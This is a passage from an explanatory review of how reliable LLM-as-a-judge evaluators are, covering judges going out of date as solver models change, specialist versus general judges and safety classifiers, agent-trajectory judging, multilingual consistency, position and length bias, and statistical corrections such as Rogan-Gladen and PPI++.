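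But the larger judge did not keep its accuracy better on newer answers. It lost the least of the three judges under SFT and the most when SFT and DPO were combined. Its gain from retraining ranked second of the three under every recipe. The researchers write that larger judges benefit more from new data, and credit a 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO. In their chart and raw accuracies, however, that judge gained 4.4 points, and it was Ministral-8B with both methods that gained 7.6.

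How a judge is trained could matter more than its size. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on older answers with both methods, scored 55.3% on newer answers, while the larger Mistral-24B, trained on newer answers with SFT alone, scored 47.7%.

The larger judge's score fell more on unseen questions than either 8B judge's did in five of the six comparisons. The version trained on newer answers with both methods scored 81.3% on questions from its training set and 71.1% on unseen ones. The untrained 24B model scored 38% on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't harder. The drop may occur because the judge memorized solutions from GPT-4o's explanations, and a larger model memorizes more of them, though the researchers didn't test this. A test that reuses training questions will overstate how well a fine-tuned judge performs, probably most for a large one.

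On MMLU-Pro, where the researchers trained only the two Mistral judges, most of the effects were smaller. The trained judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer answers, and the untrained models again lost about as much (1.3 and 1.4). Retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points and barely changed accuracy on older answers (−0.2 to +1.4). The judges lost 1.2 to 4.5 points on unseen questions. Under every recipe here, the 24B judge gained more from retraining than the 8B judge but also lost more on unseen questions. The researchers think judges go out of date more slowly on questions of knowledge than on mathematical reasoning. That may be right, but the MMLU-Pro judges also had only 10,000 training pairs, against 70,000 in mathematics, so they had less to learn from any solver.

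### Updating a judge instead of replacing it

Retraining a judge from scratch repeats the full training run each time. Continual training instead trains the outdated judge further on newer answers, which takes less compute. The researchers tested this in mathematics, using only DPO. They trained each judge for one pass through the newer data, about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for a full training run.

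| Judge | Test answers | Outdated | Continually trained | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Newer | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral-8B | Newer | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Older | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Newer | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B | Older | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

On newer answers, continual training improved on the outdated judge by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, but did not improve Ministral. All three remained about 4 points behind the judges retrained from scratch. The researchers conclude that continual training works almost as well as retraining from scratch, but the near-zero figures they cite are gains over the outdated judge, so they show how little continual training added.

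The continual-training update evened out the judges' performance on older and newer answers. Mistral-24B's gap between the two shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8, but mostly because its accuracy on older answers fell. The results also depended on a DPO setting that controls how strongly training keeps a model near its starting point. A looser setting raised Llama's gain on newer answers to 4.5 points, but left Ministral 1.7 points and Mistral-24B 3.0 points worse than before the update. More passes through the data might help, so these results are evidence about one short update, not continual training in general.

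Before paying for any of this, a developer needs to know whether the judge has gone out of date. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a check for judges that give scores. The developer first uses an older model's answers to convert scores into expected quality. For example, if 80% of the answers that the judge scored 8 out of 10 were correct, a score of 8 converts to an expected quality of 80%. When a new model arrives, people label a sample of its answers, and the developer subtracts the expected quality from each label. If the average difference is clearly above or below zero, the old conversion no longer works for this model, and the developer should refit it or stop reporting absolute quality. This can happen even when the questions are the same, because the new model may write in a style that the judge overrates. An average of zero doesn't guarantee that individual verdicts are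 right, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### What the timeline leaves out

The simulated timeline covers only nine months and sorts models more by strength than by age. It places Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, among the newer models and Ministral-8B, released a month later, among the older ones. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a solver's greater skill from the effect of a new style or training method.

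Its strongest solver gets half of the mathematics problems right, so the "newer" answers are far from those of a frontier model in late 2026. The design would also be hard to repeat with such a model, because it keeps a question only if the solver produced both a right and a wrong answer in 20 attempts. Llama-3.3-70B met that condition on just 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions. A solver that is nearly always right would leave few questions, most of them very hard.

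The judges are also dated, because they learned from GPT-4o's explanations, whereas developers now often train judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding them directly for correct verdicts. The study doesn't test whether such judges keep their accuracy longer, or how well a fine-tuned judge of frontier size would perform. The direction of its results is a reason to retest a judge on each new solver, but the point losses shouldn't be assumed to apply to current models.

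### Judges outside their specialism

A fine-tuned judge can also do worse at kinds of judging that its training didn't cover. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four early fine-tuned judges, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on one another's test sets. On its own test set, JudgeLM agreed with the answer key 82% of the time, close to GPT-4's 84%, although GPT-4 had written the key. On the test set of another judge, PandaLM, JudgeLM scored 68% and GPT-4 scored 76%.

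Changing the form of the task reduced performance more. Prometheus, a judge trained to score single answers, beat GPT-4 on its own test, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.74. When asked to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test set, it was right only 25% of the time. Having it score each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%, so much of the failure came from the unfamiliar format.

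The fine-tuned judges also often preferred a wrong answer when it was more fluent or longer. In such pairs, they chose the right answer 17% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. As evidence, they trained a text classifier about a twentieth the size of a 7B model on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM.

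Trained judges were still useful in combination with GPT-4. When JudgeLM judged the half of the cases where its confidence was highest and GPT-4 judged the rest, accuracy averaged 77.5% over four test sets, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

GPT-4 was much stronger than any of the four, so that comparison mixes the effect of specialisation with that of general ability. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, used a fairer baseline, the general model Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with Prometheus 2 (a later version of Prometheus) and four safety classifiers, which are judges trained to flag harmful content. The tasks included detecting dangerous advice, leaked personal details and remarks that could damage a company's brand.

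All five specialists did worse on average than the baseline, Qwen2.5-7B. The two ShieldGemma classifiers did about as well as random guessing, and one of them has 27 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the baseline. But Granite Guardian, the best of the specialists, beat the baseline in four of six categories within its intended use. Prometheus 2 may have done worse because it had to give yes-or-no verdicts without the reference answers it relies on. The study had only 534 items, labelled by one person, so it provides little evidence about any single category.

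Fine-tuning can make a large judge worse. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned 8B and 70B models to score answers in English, Spanish and Basque. On a test built like the training data, the fine-tuned 8B judges were competitive with the 70B models and with proprietary ones. On a different test with human scores, fine-tuning still helped the 8B judges but could harm the 70B ones. The 70B models did best on this test without fine-tuning, and in that form they transferred better than the 8B judges.

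*JudgePanel* (2026) likewise reports that specialised judges don't consistently beat general models across four benchmarks, even at 70 billion parameters. But its own compact judge is also fine-tuned and ranked first on average, so specialisation can work.

For safety classifiers, the range of the training data seems to matter more than size. In *AgentHazard* (2026), versions of one classifier with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters each flagged only 15% to 17% of harmful multi-step tasks given to AI agents. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), Mo, Wen and colleagues tested classifiers on 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 categories of harm. They argue that different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and that a single model struggles to learn them all together. They propose sending each conversation to a classifier that specialises in the relevant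 threat.

New risk topics can be easier to handle. The small classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) handled most topics that its developers had removed from its training data. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62%. The topics all came from the same dataset, so what counted as unsafe stayed much the same. A change to the rules is harder. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a classifier trained with supervised fine-tuning on the policy at one extreme of a set of five classified every image as safe when tested under the other four.

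## The same judges in mathematics, common sense, summaries and conversation

A general judge with no special training can also do well on one subject and badly on another. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested the same 16 small open models on ten kinds of judging. The models have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families.

### Ten tasks and what counts as right

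Eight of the tasks have right answers. Three are in mathematics and two in school science. The other three test general reasoning: choosing the most sensible ending to a short description (HellaSwag), identifying which noun a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), and answering questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Two solvers, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, each answered all 32,412 questions, and each judge marked the 64,824 answers correct or incorrect.

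On these eight tasks, the judges could see the reference answer, which was a worked solution in mathematics and only the right option in multiple choice. Their instructions were to compare the solver's final answer with the reference and ignore the reasoning. This was much easier than the job Zhou and colleagues gave their verifiers, which had no answer key. A program also compared the final answers with the references, and its result counted as the truth.

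The last two tasks ask for scores from 1 to 5. In one, judges rate 1,600 summaries from SummEval, and Laddha and colleagues compare the scores with human ratings. In the other, judges rate conversations based on the 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, and Laddha and colleagues compare the scores with those of two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B. A high correlation on this task therefore means a small judge scores conversations much as a large model does, which may differ from how people would score them.

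### From mathematics to common sense

Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was the most accurate judge on the eight tasks at 89.55%, just ahead of Qwen3-14B at 89.51%. Phi-4-mini, about a quarter of their size, reached 88.2%. Laddha and colleagues found that the top judges were 92% to 97% accurate in mathematics, but only 76% to 80% accurate on HellaSwag.

The gap between mathematics and general reasoning varied widely between model families. When judges had to answer in one word, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 95.9% in mathematics and 58.7% in general reasoning, a gap of 37 points. For Phi-4 and the two largest Qwen3 judges, the gap was only 9 to 11 points. The gap also varied within the Qwen3 family, reaching 22 points for Qwen3-4B.

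Within the Qwen2.5 family, a larger judge could be better or worse depending on the subject.

| Judge | School mathematics, one-word verdict | Easy science, one-word verdict | Easy science, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.6% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.1% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.5% | 60.8% | 85.9% |

These scores are plain accuracies. The two solvers answered about 85% of the easy science questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 85%. To score 60.8%, Qwen2.5-7B must have rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers. It had the right option in its prompt, so ignorance of science can't explain this. The same model scored 25 points higher when allowed to reason, which suggests that the one-word format was the main problem.

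Flaws in the test may partly explain the low scores on HellaSwag. A judge needs little common sense to check whether two options match, though Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of common sense. The strong judges' scores are also suspiciously close, with six judges from two families, ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters, all scoring between 79.2% and 79.7% when they could reason. The same six scored between 87.3% and 88.0% on easy science.

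Wrong labels are a likelier cause of the judges' close scores than separate mistakes by each judge, which would probably have spread the scores further apart. The program has to find the solver's final choice in a page of free text, and if it picks up the wrong letter, a judge that reads the answer correctly is marked wrong. The researchers show that the program nearly always found a letter, but they don't report how often it found the right one. If mislabelling is common, the best judges' 9-to-11-point gaps overstate how much worse they do outside mathematics. Wrong labels would also help explain why the best panel of three judges, voting by majority, beat Phi-4 alone by only 0.06 points.

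### When longer reasoning helps

Thirteen of the judges gave verdicts both within 10 tokens and with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. One-word verdicts were more accurate in mathematics for eight of the 13 judges, while verdicts given after reasoning were more accurate in general reasoning, also for eight. These majorities are slim, but some of the individual changes are large. On a set of altered school problems, reasoning cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 96.0% to 85.5%. On WinoGrande, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%, although it lowered the same judge's accuracy on the altered school problems by 6 points.

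When the reference answer is a number, the judge only has to check whether the solver's number matches. Extra reasoning adds little to that comparison and gives the judge more chances to go wrong. In their error analysis, Laddha and colleagues describe judges that followed the solver's plausible steps and accepted its wrong answer, despite being told to ignore those steps. By contrast, working out which noun a pronoun refers to takes several steps, and a ten-token verdict is too short to include them.

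Reasoning also made some weaker judges easier to sway. When the prompt told Phi-4-mini to act as a highly critical reviewer, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points with one-word verdicts and by 11.9 with reasoning. A prompt to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points with one-word verdicts. Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely changed under either instruction, so the stronger judge was clearly more dependable in this respect.

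### From verdicts to scores

The ranking of the judges changed when they scored conversations instead of marking answers. The table gives each judge's best accuracy on the eight tasks with right answers and its rank correlations on the two scoring tasks.

| Judge | Correct or incorrect | Summaries, against people | Conversations, against larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
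| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 88.2% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0% | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Phi-4 was the best of the 16 judges at correct-or-incorrect verdicts but came ninth at scoring conversations, behind a Qwen3 model an eighth of its size. Phi-4-Reasoning, which has the same base model but extra training to reason at length, came first at scoring conversations. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the two tasks require different skills. In their view, a verdict only requires comparing an answer with the reference, while a conversation score requires weighing accuracy, depth and helpfulness over two turns, which reasoning helps the judge do.

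Phi-4-Reasoning may agree with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B partly because all three are reasoning models, and there are no human ratings to check this against. On summaries, where the standard was set by people, Phi-4 had the highest correlation of all 16 judges. The conversation ranking also uses only 80 questions, so the order of neighbouring judges means little, although the difference between 0.57 and 0.21 is probably too large to be chance.

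Larger judges still did better on conversations in one family, Qwen3, where the correlation rose with each increase in size, from −0.03 for the 0.6B model to 0.55 for the 14B model. The three Llama judges, from 1B to 8B, all stayed between 0.05 and 0.07.

### Twenty tasks with human ratings

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, covered a wider range of tasks and used human judgments as the standard for all of them. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, has more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets, including translations, recipes, chatbot replies and steps of mathematical reasoning. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, with the human raters' original instructions where available.

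For graded ratings, the researchers measured rank correlation. For categories such as safe and unsafe, they used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On many datasets, they also estimated how well a single human rater agreed with the raters' combined judgment, as a rough upper limit for a judge.

| What the judge rates | Measure | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
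|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translations (2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in chats on set topics | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o did about as well as a person on recipes and on the factual consistency of summaries. On chat replies, people agreed with one another fairly well but GPT-4o hardly agreed with them at all, so it was failing at a task that people could manage. On conversation safety, people also agreed poorly, but GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 means that it did worse than chance. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced refusals and other invalid replies from the judge with random ones, which lowers scores on sensitive topics. But random replies pull kappa towards zero, so they can't account for a score this far below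 it.

GPT-4o had the highest average correlation on graded ratings, 0.50 against 0.43 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the two tied at 0.28 on categories. The best judge on average was often not the best for a particular task. On summary quality, GPT-4o scored 0.35, below Mixtral-8x22B at 0.54 and the smaller Mixtral-8x7B at 0.48. On graded tasks, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may attend more to surface features, as the models do, but they call this speculative.

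They advise developers to check a judge against human ratings of the particular task before using it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends checking each criterion separately. It cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A judge may rate an answer's completeness accurately and still be wrong about whether the treatment is appropriate.

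### Judging what an agent did

AI agents carry out tasks by clicking, typing and calling other software. A judge reads a record of the agent's actions and screens and decides whether it completed the task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI judges on 1,302 records from web agents that experts had labelled. For every judge, at least 30% of the records it called successful were failures. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the basket, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it.

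When a GPT-4o judge declared success, it was right 95% of the time on simple office tasks and 63% of the time on multi-step ones. Part of this drop is probably due to the agents succeeding less often, rather than to the judge failing to transfer. The figure depends on the agents' success rate, just as accuracy after filtering depends on the solver's initial accuracy, and by the experts' count, no agent completed more than 18% of the multi-step tasks.

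*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem with a nearly even mix of 492 successes and 439 failures. The records come from agents doing tasks in 68 apps on Android phones. Two to four people labelled each record independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers combined five models with six judging methods, which differ in what they show the judge and how they ask the question. The 30 resulting judges were right 76% to 91% of the time.

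The models also erred in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues picked out the records that each model misjudged under at least four of five existing methods. GPT-5-mini had 48 such records, and 30 of them were successes that it rejected, often because it relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. Of the 78 records for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 were failures that it accepted. It tended to pass half-finished work or ignore a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park.

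GPT-5.2 is newer and larger than GPT-5-mini, but it was less accurate on tasks from one of the source benchmarks, judging 88.8% correctly compared with 92.2%. That benchmark supplied only 205 records, so the difference is about seven records and could be chance. Even so, a developer can't assume the more expensive model will be more accurate.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, found that six AI judges, from a 20B open model to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed almost equally on difficult agent work. The judges scored agents' plans for using software tools, and a program scored the same plans against a reference plan. On the hardest requests, with the reference hidden from the judges, the best and worst judges' agreement with the program differed by only 0.6 to 4.3 points, depending on which model wrote the plans. Letting the judge QwQ-32B reason at length changed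 its agreement by at most 0.3 points at any level of difficulty.

The study's design explains some of this similarity. Verma and colleagues prompted judges without a reference to give full marks by default, which pushes their scores together. They also made requests harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the same reference plan. A judge of any size will struggle to tell which of several reasonable plans the user had in mind.

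### The same answer in another language

A judge should give the same verdict on an answer and on its exact translation. Fu and Liu (2025) tested this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with five models, five tasks and 25 languages. Every answer the models judged was the reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. Kappa averaged about 0.3, and verdicts were least consistent in languages with little training text, such as Telugu.

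The low average makes some judges look more erratic than they were. When a judge nearly always gives the same verdict, chance agreement is very high, so kappa can be low even when most verdicts match. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers to reading questions and had a kappa of only 0.14, which works out to the same verdict in about 96% of comparisons between two languages. Other low scores did reflect inconsistent verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B accepted only 54% of the reference translations, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

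Fu and Liu conclude that neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly makes a judge more consistent. Aya-Expanse, a 32B model built for many languages, showed no clear advantage over the general models. But GPT-4o's kappas were often about twice those of GPT-3.5, so a stronger model could still help. Judges were also usually more consistent when giving yes-or-no verdicts than grades from 1 to 5.

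A judge that gives consistent verdicts across languages may still disagree with people. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study that compared a judge with human raters. Average kappa was 0.49 when the judge chose between two answers and 0.31 when it rated a single answer. Agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

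### Missing knowledge, a different skill or divided raters

If a judge does badly on a new task because it lacks knowledge, a larger model or a reference answer should help. Lack of knowledge could explain the weak results in languages with little training text, although Fu and Liu's finding on model size suggests that scale alone won't fix it. Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes in easy science don't fit this explanation, since the judge was shown the right option.

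A task can also require a different skill. The clearest sign is that a judge's results change when the form of the verdict changes but the material stays the same. This happened when Prometheus, a judge trained to score single answers, had to choose between two. Phi-4's fall from first place to ninth may be another case, but the conversations differ from the eight earlier tasks in both subject and form. In such cases, changing the question or using a judge trained for the task may help more than using a larger model.

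Human raters may also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. In one study cited by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting facts from documents. On complex medical reasoning, judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

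A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would get a similar advantage without having better judgment than the experts, because each expert is sometimes in the minority. GPT-5.5 matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, but ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

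Disagreement among experts can also hide differences between judges. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts and AI judges checked whether answers met a list of criteria. The small model o4-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 both agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. The developers chose o4-mini because it cost less. If GPT-4.1 was the better judge, the experts might have disagreed too often for their ratings to show it.

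## Replacing the judge or the judged model in a comparison

A developer who compares models with an AI judge will eventually replace the judge, because a better one comes out or the provider withdraws the old one. The judged models change even more often, since the judge is used to evaluate new ones. Both kinds of replacement can change the scores for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

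### Larger judges and newer releases

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and replaced the judge along two upgrade paths. One path used increasingly large Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other used four successive MiniMax releases, M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. They also tested two judges from other developers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro.

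In three of the four datasets, the judge chooses between two answers. LLMBar contains pairs built to mislead judges, PandaLM covers a broad range of subjects, and the Chatbot Arena sample records people's preferences between chatbots. In the fourth, a sample from Judge's Verdict, the judge grades answers to technical questions on a three-level scale.

| Dataset | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
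|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests between neighbouring judges on the same path. After they corrected for the number of tests, the only gains that remained significant were those from 1.7B to 4B on LLMBar (46.3% to 61.7%) and Arena. On the sets of pairs, no MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 points.

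Failing to detect gains from the other upgrades is weak evidence that they had no effect. The test counts only items on which exactly one of the two judges is right. If these make up 15% of the items, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 5 points on LLMBar, 4 on PandaLM and 2.5 on Arena. Correcting for 18 tests raises these thresholds to about 7, 5 and 3 points. A release that improved the judge by 2 points would usually go undetected, although three such releases would add up to 6 points. Drawing a different sample from Arena also moved accuracy by up to 3.2 points, more than any MiniMax release did. On Judge's Verdict, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the drop from 59.5% to 53.0% could be due to chance.

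Switching to another developer's judge sometimes made a much larger difference. GLM-5.1 beat Qwen3-32B by 22 points on LLMBar and 15 on Judge's Verdict. Better judges were therefore available, though none was best on all four datasets.

The software around a judge can also change its score. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each pair, which raised accuracy by up to 32 points. But when the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer. It didn't count these cases, so part of the gain may come from unreadable verdicts.

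### Position and verbosity bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and verbosity bias is its tendency to favour the longer answer whatever the content. Yang and colleagues measured both on LLMBar only. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. Their measure of verbosity bias, which uses harmless padding text, was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Across the eight judges on the two paths, more accurate judges tended to change fewer verdicts after a swap (a correlation of −0.96). However, M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, changed more verdicts than the other three MiniMax judges.

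In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the judge's share of votes for the first position was from 50%. The table compares four judges with later models from the same product lines. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance level. MT-Bench contains the human votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, and each JudgeBench pair has an objectively correct choice.

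| Older → newer judge | MT-Bench agreement | JudgeBench agreement | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 0.045 → 0.083 |
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.37 | 0.047 → 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.84 | 0.002 → 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.63 → 0.78 | 0.008 → 0.015 |

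All four newer judges did better on JudgeBench, three of them by a wide margin, which is good evidence that newer judges help when there is a correct answer. Agreement with human preferences changed far less, and position bias rose in three of the four cases. Order can still affect verdicts when the bias figure is low, because switches towards the first position cancel out switches towards the second. The choice of test also matters when a developer picks a new judge. Llama-3.3-70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

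To measure verbosity bias, Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues reported larger figures, but they added padding to answers instead of comparing answers that already differed in length, so the two results don't conflict. Correlations so close to zero are still surprising, because even a fair judge would tend to choose longer answers if they contained more useful material.

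*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why length bias is harder to correct than position bias. Showing the judge the same pair in both orders changes only position, which isolates its effect. Length usually varies with content, so you can't tell from verdicts alone which of the two swayed the judge. A correction for length therefore depends on an assumption about how length relates to quality.

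### Correcting scores for known errors

If people have labelled some of the judged answers, a developer can avoid listing biases one by one and correct for the judge's total error. The formula given earlier links the true share of correct answers, *p*, to the share the judge accepts, *q*:

*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* = *p* × (TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR, and therefore

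*p* = (*q* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, where *p* is the share of people who have a disease. It works if the two rates are right for the model being judged. Suppose a developer measures these rates on model A and then judges model B, whose mistakes are more convincing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
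| Truly correct | 60% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's TNR | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Judge accepts | 66% | 80% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 60% | 50% |
| Corrected with A's rates | 60% | 83% |

Using A's rates for B gives (0.80 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. The worse model now appears to be 23 points ahead, up from 14 points in the uncorrected scores, so the correction has made the comparison worse.

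Correcting both models' scores with the same TPR and TNR can't fix a wrong ranking. The correction divides the raw gap by (TPR + TNR − 1), which only undoes the shrinking described earlier. That number is positive for any judge better than chance, so the division can enlarge the gap, here from 14 points to 23, but can't reverse it.

### One calibration for several models

The labelled sample used to estimate a judge's error rates is called a calibration set. Reusing one set for every model saves labelling, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, worked out what this costs in accuracy. As the samples grow, the error in the corrected score approaches

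[*p* × (own TPR − borrowed TPR) − (1 − *p*) × (own TNR − borrowed TNR)] / (borrowed TPR + borrowed TNR − 1).

For model B, this is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 33 points. Labelling more of A's answers doesn't reduce it.

In the formula, which error rate matters most depends on how accurate B is. If B were correct 95% of the time, the same mismatch in TNR would add only 3.3 points, because B would give few wrong answers for the judge to accept. That may still exceed the gap between two leading models. At that accuracy, a mismatch in TPR matters much more, and a difference of 0.05 would shift B's score by about 8 points.

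Fiedler simulated a comparison in which the second model was 5 points better. The judge was weak on the first model's answers, with TPR + TNR − 1 at 0.3. When that figure was 0.6 on the second model's answers, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true gap than the raw verdicts did, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap less often.

An alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), uses a labelled sample of each judged model's answers. It measures how much the judge overstates the model's accuracy on that sample and subtracts this from the share of the model's answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 80% of B's answers, and its acceptance rate on the labelled sample is 30 percentage points higher than the share that are correct, the estimate of B's accuracy is 50%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are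 less informative. PPI++ stayed reliable throughout the simulations.

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed. The shared correction used only labels for Qwen's answers, while PPI++ used the same number of labels split between the two models. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

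| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In all four comparisons, both the raw verdicts and the shared correction put Qwen ahead, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie. In biology, Gemma was actually ahead. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly there but made Gemma's lead almost three times too large.

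The biology failure came mostly from judges rejecting correct answers. Both judges accepted 75% of Gemma's correct answers and about 98% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because the judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but only the final letter was checked against the answer key. Rejecting a right answer for poor reasoning therefore counted as a judging error.

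Fiedler recommends comparing TPR + TNR − 1 for the two models before sharing a calibration set. In biology, the difference was clear for both judges. In mathematics, it was not statistically significant for either judge, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead. Passing this check is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration set when two models are close.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the same error formula for AI agents, whose records vary in length and kind. In an analysis they cite of web-agent records from AgentRewardBench, three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of records and 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, but using an average TPR would underrate an agent that tends to produce long records.

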